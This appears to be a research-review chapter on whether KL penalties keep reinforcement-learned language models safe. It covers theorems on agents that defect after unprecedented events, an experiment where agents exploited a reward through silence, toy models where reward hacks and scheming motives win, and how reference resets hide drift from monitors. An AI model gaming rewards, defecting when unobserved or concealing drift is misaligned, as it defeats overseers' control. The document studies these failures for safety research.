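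For every program in the mixture, the proof builds a second one that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to a policy that searches for high reward. The new program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. Because the two make the same predictions until E happens, data from before E cannot change the ratio of their weights. (Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior relies on the same device.) When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's posterior weight is therefore on programs which predict that the trusted people will now maximise reward. The imitator's probability for any later sequence of actions is then at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability under the reward-maximising policy, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

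If Δ is 100 bits, the KL divergence from the reference is 69 nats. This total stays the same however long the agent goes on to run, because only the switch adds to it. An agent that is allowed 0.001 nats per token accumulates a 69-nat allowance in about 69,000 tokens. It can also save its whole allowance by imitating the reference until a suitable event occurs, since imitation adds no divergence.

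The theorem is about high reward, not harm. Cohen and colleagues connect the two with a scenario in which the agent can get the most reward by taking control of whatever determines its reward and stopping people from interfering. If only strategies like that come close to the maximum, the theorem's low-penalty policy is one of them. The trusted people would never behave that way, but the penalty does not rule it out, because the imitator has no data on how they act after E.

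### Why more imitation data barely helps

The amount of imitation data does not appear in the bound and matters only indirectly, because more data leaves fewer simple events that are still new. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest thing that happened to someone for the first time last month with the simplest new thing in that person's second month of life. The recent event takes longer to describe, so K(E) grows with experience.

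But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "the step number is T", because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

Such a number might lie so far ahead that no real agent would reach it, but some nearer numbers are almost as simple. The next power of two always arrives before the step count doubles, and its exponent is enough to specify it. Around step one billion, the exponent is 30, which takes five binary digits plus a fixed amount of code. With a billion times more experience, the exponent is 60, which takes six. A billionfold increase in data therefore adds about one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the description of this particular event. Outside mathematics, Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which keep encountering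 unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Some other measures of distance would be worse than KL divergence. If developers limited the total variation distance to 0.01, a policy could give a 1% probability to any response, even one that the reference never gives. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions whose probability rises are those that are optimal for the flawed utility function, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the policy from giving any probability to responses that the reference never gives.

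### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to test whether an optimizer would exploit an imitator in this way. The reference was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, which only predicts text. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

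The first attempt used the usual method, a fixed penalty per token, and failed. Once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When the penalty was raised enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. One possible reason is the structure of the task, in which a change of style adds to the divergence once but earns reward on every reply. If thirty replies score 0.5 each, the total reward is 15, but at β = 0.1 the penalty for a one-time divergence of 20 nats is only 2.

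So they built a network that takes a KL budget for the whole episode as an input and cannot exceed it. The network sets how much of the remaining budget to use at each token. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. The classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. A cheerful reply would have scored higher, but silence takes few tokens, so many more scored replies fit into the conversation. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in still more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agents to change the spacing or keep every line empty, but they used almost all of it moving in that direction, with moderate success.

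In both cases, the agents used most of their KL budget in the first few lines. After several empty lines from the teacher, the base model assigns high probability to another, so staying silent adds little KL. When Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, the KL per token fell, but silence did not become less frequent, and with 20 nats it became more frequent.

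They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two teachers named. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most about 5 percentage points either way.

| Comparison | Chosen as better | Chosen as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
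| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but transcripts full of blank lines don't need a good one.

Cohen and colleagues infer that the agents had moved further from real people than from the base model. A budget of 10 nats can make a pattern certain if the base model produces it once in 22,000 conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This is a guess about the data, which they did not search. If it is right, the base model overestimates how often teachers stay silent, and the agents exploited that error.

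### How far the argument reaches

The theorem is about Solomonoff induction, so it may not apply to trained networks. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable and gives some weight to every program, including those that imitate people until E and then maximise reward. Nobody has shown that a language model gives similar weight to such a pattern. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should raise concern about networks that reason more and more carefully. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Both arguments give reason to suspect that trained networks share the problem, but neither provides an estimate of how much weight an actual model gives to the pattern.

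How much the theorem matters also depends on the size of the KL budget. A budget of 20 nats corresponds to 29 bits, and it is hard to imagine fitting a program that searches over plans and updates beliefs into 29 bits of any ordinary programming language. At budgets this tight, the theorem probably guarantees nothing. A budget of 1,000 nats, which a β of 0.001 can permit, corresponds to 1,443 bits, or about 180 characters of code, and at that size the theorem is much more worrying. Cohen and colleagues conclude that one would need a fairly tight limit on lifetime KL, not that every limit fails.

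The theorem also proves that a policy exists without showing that training would find it. A sequence of actions with probability 2^(−100) is too unlikely to turn up by chance, so training would never get to reinforce it. The silent teacher was easier to find because the agent could reach it gradually, with each extra blank line making the next more likely. To reach the theorem's policy, a model would need either a similar path of small improvements or the ability to reason out the strategy in advance. The argument is therefore about capable optimizers, and short runs on small models provide little evidence for or against it.

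The experiment tested only part of the reasoning. In the theorem, policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple for a different reason and merely happens to score well under this reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents also did not wait for an unprecedented event, but used most of their KL budget immediately. The experiment does show that simple, unhuman behaviour can lie within 10 or 20 nats of a real base model, and that ordinary reinforcement learning can find it.

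In one respect, the experiment tested the penalty under harder conditions than usual, because the reference model had received no safety training. Such training may make unsafe responses much less likely under the reference model. But by the arithmetic above, each thousandfold reduction in probability counts for only 6.9 nats, and the reduction extends to new situations only as far as the training generalises.

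### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL constraint and changing the imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already described a pessimistic imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks the person for help.

At each step, the imitator ranks its models of the person by posterior probability. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. If one remaining model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the only other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. It asks for help with the remaining probability,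 0.3. If any remaining model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

The guarantee follows in one line. If the true model of the person, μ, is among those that remain, the pessimistic imitator ν_α never gives an action more probability than the person does. Since a smaller number in the denominator makes the logarithm larger,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

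A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the actual person. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight, so a small enough α makes losing the true model as unlikely as one wants.

This remedy closes the gap between the imitator and the person, but the rare-event bound still applies to the person's own behaviour. With ten nats of KL divergence, a policy can always take an action that the person takes once in 22,000 times, so the remedy protects completely only against actions that the person would never take.

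A smaller α also means more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions. The sum of the cubes is finite, so requests become rarer, but they may never stop. For example, the bound permits a probability of asking that falls like 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

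In a toy example, an imitator took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. Each client had four preferences, each with three possible strengths, which gave 3¹² or 531,441 models of the agent. With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. A client wanted a recommendation in only three-eighths of those steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of recommendations. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. With a uniform prior over the models, the theorem's bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is far too large to predict the number of requests. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do not know whether they can improve the bound's dependence on α.

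The guarantee also assumes that the true model of the person is among the hypotheses. If it is not, the inequality can fail. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this assumption is infeasible in many real settings. Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a language model, so they report no experiment on it. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility.

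Later theoretical papers extend the idea of asking for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) analyses an agent that acts alone in states similar to those it has already asked about and otherwise asks a mentor. The goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) pursues reward by default but hands control to a mentor when its estimate of future value falls below a threshold. It also follows mentors at random intervals, less and less often, so that it can learn good strategies without trying anything that all the mentors would avoid.

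Mentors can be expensive, or too slow for a large-scale system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) instead lets the agent abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. This fails if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe way to discover which actions are worthwhile.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, readers raised a different objection, that an agent held close to human behaviour can't do much that people cannot. One commenter replied that if you can extrapolate from past rewards, you can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too, though "normal does not imply safe". The answer was that rewards generalise further than behaviour does. A person can recognise that someone has won a chess game or cured malaria even if no person would have thought of some of the steps. Cohen and colleagues accept the limitation.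 They expect their method to allow performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic, but not the best possible.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

Developers could instead limit how many times more likely any response becomes. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent of this kind, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, described the method in an announcement, *New paper* (2015). The agent starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction (the top 10% for a 0.1-quantilizer), in proportion to their base probabilities.

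A 0.1-quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected cost of its behaviour is at most ten times that of the base distribution, however one defines cost. For a 0.01-quantilizer the factor is 100. Taylor proved that quantilizers get the most expected utility of any strategy that meets this condition.

A cap on the ratio also limits KL, but the converse doesn't hold. With a cap of 10, KL can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, and the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 1 in 100,000. A policy limited only to a KL of 2.3 nats can raise the probability of the same event to about 1 in 5. This is possible because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 200,000 on a fifth of the responses stays within the limit if the rest hardly change.

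When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum makes no output more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. With pass-or-fail rewards and β close to zero, the optimum becomes a quantilizer, sampling from the reference model's correct answers in their original proportions. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the optimum is a 0.1-quantilizer.

A cap on how much an agent can raise the probability of any behaviour would also block the route to the reward-maximising policy in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, if it applied to the agent's whole life. If the imitator gives that policy a share of 2^(−100), a 0.1-quantilizer over entire lifetimes raises it to at most ten times that. But caps on separate decisions multiply, just as KL adds up over tokens. An agent that quantilizes each decision separately at 0.1 could raise the probability of a sequence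 of 31 decisions by a factor of 10³¹, which is more than 2¹⁰⁰. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the weaknesses of quantilizers. Quantilizers can also do badly when ordinary actions often turn out either very well or very badly. The harms and benefits may balance for people, but the quantilizer can multiply the harms by ten without multiplying the benefits.

PPO's clipping does not impose a cap of this kind. It removes the incentive to push a sampled token's probability ratio outside a narrow range, but it does not apply to tokens that were not sampled. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) cites a result that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily large, or even infinite, while every sampled ratio is inside the range. Each new batch also resets the policy that the ratio is measured against, so even if no ratio ever exceeded 1.1, a token's probability could grow almost 14,000-fold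 over a hundred batches.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) caps the likelihood ratio between a new policy and one already known to be safe, and chooses the cap from data instead of guessing it. The method collects responses from the safe policy and records which ones broke a constraint. Weighting each response by its likelihood ratio gives an estimate of how often the new policy would break the constraint, and the cap keeps any single response from dominating that estimate. The method raises the cap from a cautious value while the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, stays below the user's chosen level. When the system runs, it draws responses from the optimised policy and rejects some of them so that the rest obey the cap. This requires no retraining, and the guarantee holds for a finite amount of data. In a test on designing biological molecules, a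 moderate limit on risk even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs.

The guarantee assumes that the environment does not change between calibration and use, so it does not cover the unprecedented events in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. It limits how often the system breaks a constraint, but only if someone has thought to measure that constraint. If a failure is so rare that the safe policy's data contain no example of it, guaranteeing a low risk would require either a very large calibration set or a cap so tight that the system stays close to the safe policy.

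## The view that the starting point decides only what the reward leaves open

Defenders and critics of the KL penalty both focus on how far training moves a model, but a third view holds that the direction matters more. Many motives lead to the same rewarded behaviour. When two of them earn equal reward, the starting point determines which one the model ends up with. When one earns more, enough training favours it wherever the model started.

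Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known case in which a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Running right and looking for the coin both earn full reward on every such level, so no amount of training on those levels can separate the two habits, and the difference shows only when someone moves the coin.

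*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses "motivation" to mean a pattern of computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result, such as passing the tests. A model can contain many such patterns, active in different situations, without having one coherent goal.

### Two weights and one training example

A linear model with two weights shows how a starting point persists and how it can shift by accident. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for input (x₁, x₂). Its weights start at (0, 3), and it trains on one example with target 2.

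Suppose first that the input is (1, 0). Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights only along the input, so the second weight has a gradient of zero. Training ends with the weights at (2, 3). The model's prediction for the input (0, 1), which it never trained on, starts at 3 and stays there even after a billion steps.

If the input is instead (1, 0.1), the initial prediction is 0.3, which is 1.7 too low, and each step moves the second weight a tenth as far as the first. Training stops when the weights have moved by c(1, 0.1), where 1.01c = 1.7. They end near (1.68, 3.17). The prediction for (0, 1) has risen from 3 to 3.17, although no training example used that input. With a target of −2, it would have fallen to 2.77.

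If the first weight stands for skill at coding and the second for honesty with users, the input (1, 0) is a coding task that does not use honesty, and (1, 0.1) is a coding task that shares a feature with honesty. Leakage through the shared feature can strengthen or weaken honesty, and it stops once the model has learned the task.

Adding a second example removes the freedom. If the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) both have target 2, only the weights (2, 0) fit both, so the second weight must eventually fall from 3 to 0. The effect of the starting point then disappears, but this can happen long after the error has become small. With a step size of 0.5 on half the summed squared error, one step brings both predictions within 0.16 of the target and leaves the second weight at about 3.1. Halving that weight takes about 280 more steps, because the two examples differ so little.

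### Agents that kept an old goal

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found similar persistence in small agents that searched mazes for coloured shapes. Twelve agents learned to reach a single kind of object. Another 96 had a second training stage of 3 million steps, with a new goal or, in a few cases, the same one. Brown and Young tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects placed in mazes, recording which object each agent reached first. Agents given a new goal still favoured features of their first goal, even features the new goal lacked.

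The stages also interacted. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent came to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

Brown and Young model these preferences with a few variables that training repeatedly moves to the nearest values that satisfy the current task. The linear example works the same way, since (1.68, 3.17) is the point nearest to (0, 3) among all the weights that fit the example. Brown and Young studied small networks in 8-by-8 mazes, and their second stage gave no reward for abandoning the first goal.

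### Geodesic's toy models

In July 2026, Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, published toy models of how a policy's starting point affects reinforcement learning. The policy chooses among three actions. Each has an adjustable score θᵢ and a reward rᵢ, and the probabilities are

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

With r̄ for the policy's average reward, the gradient of that average with respect to each score is

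$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

This is the gradient from the earlier example with responses A, B and C. Real training estimates it from samples. If a batch of G responses contains action i nᵢ times and has average reward r̂, the update is

$$\Delta\theta_i=\eta\,\frac{n_i}{G}\,(r_i-\hat r)$$

where η is the learning rate.

Suppose that actions 1 and 2 tie for the highest reward and action 3 earns less. Subtracting one gradient from the other gives

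$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(r_1-\bar r)$$

While action 3 still has some probability, the second factor is positive, so whichever tied action is more probable pulls further ahead. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic, and it raised the ratio of A to B.

Even a small initial lead can grow large during training. Suppose an aligned way of solving a task starts with probability 6%, a misaligned way with 4%, and failure with 90%. Under the exact gradient, the ratio of aligned to misaligned grows from 1.5 to about 12 when the policy's success rate reaches 99%, and to about 36 at 99.9%. At the optimum with a KL penalty, the ratio would still be 1.5.

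Geodesic plots policies as points in a triangle whose corners represent always taking one action. With exact gradients and two actions tied on reward, five paths from different starting points head for the corner of whichever tied action was more probable at the start. A second plot shows 20 runs that estimate the gradient from samples and start with the tied actions equally probable. These runs end up in different places because whichever action happens to be sampled more often in the early batches gains a lead. The spread is wider with small batches and a high learning rate, so two runs from the same safe model can end up behaving differently.

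Other simplified models behave differently. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) analyses one in which reinforcement learning ends with a balanced distribution over answers. Geodesic also notes that the exact dynamics in its plots depend on how it parameterises the policy.

### When the hack pays more

In another of Geodesic's models, the rewards differ. An honest attempt succeeds on 80% of tasks, so its average reward is 0.8, while a hack that fools the scoring program always earns 1. With exact gradients, a policy that starts with the two equally likely learns to hack. If the hack starts out much rarer, the policy learns honest work first, but the gradient still favours the hack over honest work, and with more steps the policy moves to the hack.

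How much time a good start buys follows from the gradient. Once the policy has stopped failing outright, it chooses only between honest work and the hack. Writing p for the probability of the hack gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=0.4\,p\,(1-p)$$

At a learning rate of 1, a hack that starts at 1% reaches one half after about 270 steps. From 0.1% it takes about 2,500 steps, and from 0.01% about 25,000. Making the hack ten times rarer delays it roughly tenfold, but the unpenalised policy always reaches it eventually. The same reduction has a much smaller effect at the penalised optimum, where it offsets only 2.3 nats of reward.

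Sampling makes the delay unreliable. Geodesic ran the same model with small batches and large steps from four starting points. Some runs learned the hack from starting points that had avoided it for the same number of steps under exact gradients, because those runs happened to sample the hack early and reinforced it.

Geodesic's last model adds motives, which it calls cognitive patterns. The policy first draws a pattern k with probability qₖ, and the pattern then determines how likely each action is. The average reward can be written as

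$$\bar r=\sum_k q_k\,\rho_k,\qquad \rho_k=\sum_a \pi(a|k)\,r_a$$

so each pattern has an effective reward ρₖ, and the patterns compete exactly as the actions did. One pattern usually fails. An aligned and a misaligned pattern succeed equally often in training, but the misaligned one does worse in new situations. Geodesic ran training from three starting mixtures. The three success curves in training were indistinguishable, yet only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern did well in the new situations. No test on the training tasks could have revealed which run was which.

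### A forecast from the first step

Geodesic presents its models as aids to intuition and does not claim that language models follow them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, tests a similar equation on real training runs. It describes a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of responses and scores g standard deviations better than the alternatives. If L is the behaviour's log-odds, then

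$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. Behaviours with positive g spread, those with negative g shrink, and those with g near zero stay as common as they were after supervised fine-tuning. This is the middle view in one line.

Reflection AI fitted the constant on a single run and measured π and g before reinforcement learning began, using a few dozen scored groups of responses. It also derived a version of the equation for the reward itself. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in the separate parts of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. The correlation was 0.46 for a simpler forecast based only on the starting model's best result in several attempts. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether an unwanted behaviour would become more or less common when the reward changed, and the team used these forecasts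 to suppress needless formatting and template-heavy answers.

A grader can see needless formatting, but a hidden motive may not show in the response. These results are therefore stronger evidence for the claim about rewards that discriminate than for the claim about motives that no reward can separate.

Reflection AI's equation also treats ties differently from Geodesic's model. It compares responses that show a behaviour with all the others, and if the two groups have the same average score, neither gains. In Geodesic's model, two tied methods both beat a third that fails, and the more common one gains more. So a trait that appears equally often in good and bad answers, such as a fondness for certain words, should stay about as common as it was, but a trait tied to one of two successful methods could become dominant or disappear.

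### Selection and priors over motives

Mallen and Shlegeris apply the same reasoning to more capable systems. They too liken reinforcement learning to Bayesian inference, and their "implicit priors" cover everything besides reward that makes a motive likely. They describe three sorts of motive that could all earn the maximum reward in an idealised training run:

- Fitness-seeking, which includes wanting reward itself or wanting influence over the deployed model's behaviour.
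- Scheming, in which the model wants something in the long run, such as power, and scores well because that helps it get deployed.
- A patchwork of narrower motives, each of which earns reward in some situations.

All three can behave alike in training and very differently afterwards. A schemer would seek power in deployment, while a patchwork might keep behaving much as it did in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) repeats that almost identical training behaviour can lead to radically different outcomes.

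The motive developers intended is often missing from this list. If a coding test is wrong, a model that wants to do what the user meant will fail it, while a model that wants to pass tests will not. The intended motive then gets less reward, and Mallen and Shlegeris expect such flaws to become harder to avoid as tasks get more difficult. They don't rule that motive out, because developers never optimise a model arbitrarily hard. Many current models probably finish training without having tried some hacks that would have raised their reward.

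Mallen and Shlegeris expect enough selection to eventually overwhelm the influence of pretraining, but a different sort of prior can survive prolonged training. For example, if a schemer only ever needs to earn reward in training, the rest of its motive may fade until it wants only reward.

They also describe how the starting point could matter even when rewards differ. An AI that is caught and penalised for a hack early in training may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Their model doesn't capture this kind of history, and the *Clarifying* post adds that it omits how an AI's own reflection affects its motives.

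### Choosing among characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe more specifically what the starting point contains. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AIs. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and each training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. A model that learns to write insecure code without being asked may also express a wish to harm people, because a character who would write such code unasked is more likely to express that wish. If the prompt asks for insecure code, the same examples are weak evidence about the character, and the model does not start expressing a wish to harm people.

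On this account, leakage follows the associations between traits in human writing. In one experiment, training on the Assistant's replies even changed how a model predicted a coin flip in a user's message. Anthropic's researchers wrote messages in which a user promises one of two tasks depending on the flip, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's text. In one message, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

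Marks and colleagues are unsure whether this picture will survive much more reinforcement learning. They expect that scaling it up massively would give models more opportunity to develop goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character, and would make them less like their pretrained versions. Networks that start from random weights can already learn superhuman chess with no characters to draw on. But adapting an existing character is often the simplest way to fit the training data, though that may change if models learn, for example, to run hundreds of factories or work with data that no human senses. Reinforcement learning grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice this picture becoming a worse guide over that year, though they were relying on experience rather than measurement.

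### Shaping which motives a model explores

If reward leaves motives open, developers may be able to choose among them easily. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2026, distinguishes what a model tries during training from why it tries it. A model that finds a flaw in the scoring program might treat it as a confusing feature of the task or as an exploit. Both versions earn the same reward, so steering the model towards the first interpretation doesn't lower its reward. Training therefore puts much less pressure on the model to get around this steering than it would if developers tried to block the hack itself.

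Developers could steer a model's motives by framing the task in prompts, discarding responses with suspicious reasoning, or adjusting internal activations associated with a character. The post also lists KL regularisation, but notes that it doesn't target motives specifically and may therefore reduce capability. It warns that a model that understands its training could steer its own motives by producing high-scoring responses that express the ones it prefers to keep.

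The weak point is that the stated motive may not be what drives behaviour. A model might learn to describe its intentions as kind while acting on something else, much as people rationalise. The post acknowledges that no existing experiment cleanly separates the effects of shaping motives from those of shaping actions.

### Ties that break

The view is reassuring only where safe and unsafe behaviour earn the same reward, and a tie on short tasks may not last on long ones. Suppose a cautious agent refuses to use passwords it happens to find, which gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each step, while a reckless agent never fails. In the table, the penalised column shows how much the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of recklessness. The last column shows roughly how long an unpenalised policy that starts out 1% reckless takes to become mostly reckless, using exact gradients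 and a learning rate of 1.

| Steps in the task | Success when cautious | Odds of recklessness multiplied by | Training steps until mostly reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.1 | 5,400 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.6 | 570 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 557 | 86 |

Caution that would appear to a developer to tie on ten-step tasks loses badly on thousand-step tasks, even with the KL penalty. Geodesic Research says that long-horizon reinforcement learning may be the most critical source of misalignment, and that the field has not seriously tested how far a good starting point can resist it. Young, who works there, and colleagues predict that such training selects for early forms of gaming the training process.

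Variety in the training tasks can also break ties. *Physics of RL* (2026) models competition between reasoning about how the scoring works and a separate skill for each kind of task. Reasoning about scoring transfers between kinds of task, so training on each new kind strengthens it on all of them. In the simulations, it could win from a very small starting probability if training was diverse enough. The boundary between winning and losing was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The result assumes that reasoning about scoring gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the separate skills do. Nobody has yet checked either assumption in a language model.

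The effect may occur in practice. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model increasingly followed hints about a field labelled "score" or "grade" as training went on, but not when the field was labelled "cost" or "loss". Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving models a relatively harmless motive for scoring well, but notes an important uncertainty about whether this motive would completely displace the aligned ones.

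Some ties could instead break in favour of the honest motive. Geodesic points out that a model with a scheming motive may occasionally misjudge its moment and defect, losing reward that an honest model would keep. Reasoning about how to serve a hidden goal also takes time, so training that rewards speed would favour a model that skips it. Harder tasks therefore make it less likely that two motives will earn exactly the same reward, but the difference won't always favour the worse motive.

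### What this view predicts

A model might have two safe habits at the start of a long run with no KL penalty, one that doesn't reduce reward on the training tasks and one that reduces it slightly on each. The middle view predicts that the second habit will fade and the first will mostly remain, even though both belong to the same model and so have gone through the same KL divergence and number of steps. If safety depended mainly on staying close to the reference, the two habits should persist or fade together. Critics of the penalty would also expect the second habit to fade, but their theorem is about which policies fit within a KL budget and gives no reason for the first habit to survive when that budget is large.

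The view also predicts that lengthening the tasks can weaken a habit more than lengthening the run. A habit that survives 10,000 steps of training on short problems might disappear within a hundred steps on long ones, with the same β and starting weights. Before training starts, a developer could check for this by measuring whether responses that show the habit get lower scores on the longer tasks.

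The hardest prediction to check is that two models can have identical training curves and still behave differently outside training because they started with different motives. Testing it requires taking two models with equal skill but different dispositions, giving both the same reinforcement learning, and evaluating them on tasks where those motives would lead to different behavior.

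## Whether the reference policy stays fixed during long training

The argument that training moves towards a fixed target, however long it lasts, assumes that the reference policy stays the same throughout. In some of the best-documented long runs, developers replaced the reference policy during training, and many other runs used no reference policy. The first disagreement between the three views is therefore partly about what developers do.

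### What a reset does

Suppose developers train a model to the penalised optimum, make the result the new reference, and train again with the same reward and the same β. Write π₀ for the original model and πₖ for the model after round k. Each round multiplies the previous policy by the same factor and renormalises:

$$\pi_k(y|x)\propto\pi_{k-1}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting each round into the next gives, after K rounds,

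$$\pi_K(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, K rounds at β end at the same policy as one round at β/K. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) both derive this result. The exponent on the evidence grows with the number of rounds, so resets remove the cap that a fixed reference and β put on the evidence's weight.

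In the earlier two-response example, the unsafe response starts with probability 0.001 and earns one more unit of reward than the safe one. At β = 1 with a fixed reference, the unsafe response's probability never rises above 0.0027. The table shows how that probability changes when the reference is reset after every round.

| Round | Unsafe probability at the end | KL from that round's reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
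|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 6.4 |

The probability of the unsafe response passes one half in the seventh round, because its log-odds start at −6.9 and rise by 1 each round. If the probability had started at one in a million, this would have taken 14 rounds. With a starting probability of 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.1 instead of 1, it would have taken 70.

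A developer who monitored only the KL from the current reference would never see it exceed 0.12 nats, although the model ends 6.4 nats from the original. To notice the change, the developer would have to keep the original model and measure the KL from it.

Resetting the reference also undermines a hard KL budget. With a budget of 1 nat and a fixed reference, a policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 0.095. If the developers then reset the reference and allow another nat, the policy can raise it to 0.68. After a second reset, making the event certain takes only 0.39 nats. The limit on lifetime KL that Cohen and colleagues recommend therefore has to be measured from one fixed policy.

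Some of the prior survives any number of exact rounds. Two responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, since each round multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The limit for pass-or-fail rewards still applies, because it holds at every β, including β/K. If the original model solves half its problems, a thousand exact resets can at most double the probability of any behaviour on those problems. Resets do the most damage on hard problems where an unsafe method succeeds more often than a safe one.

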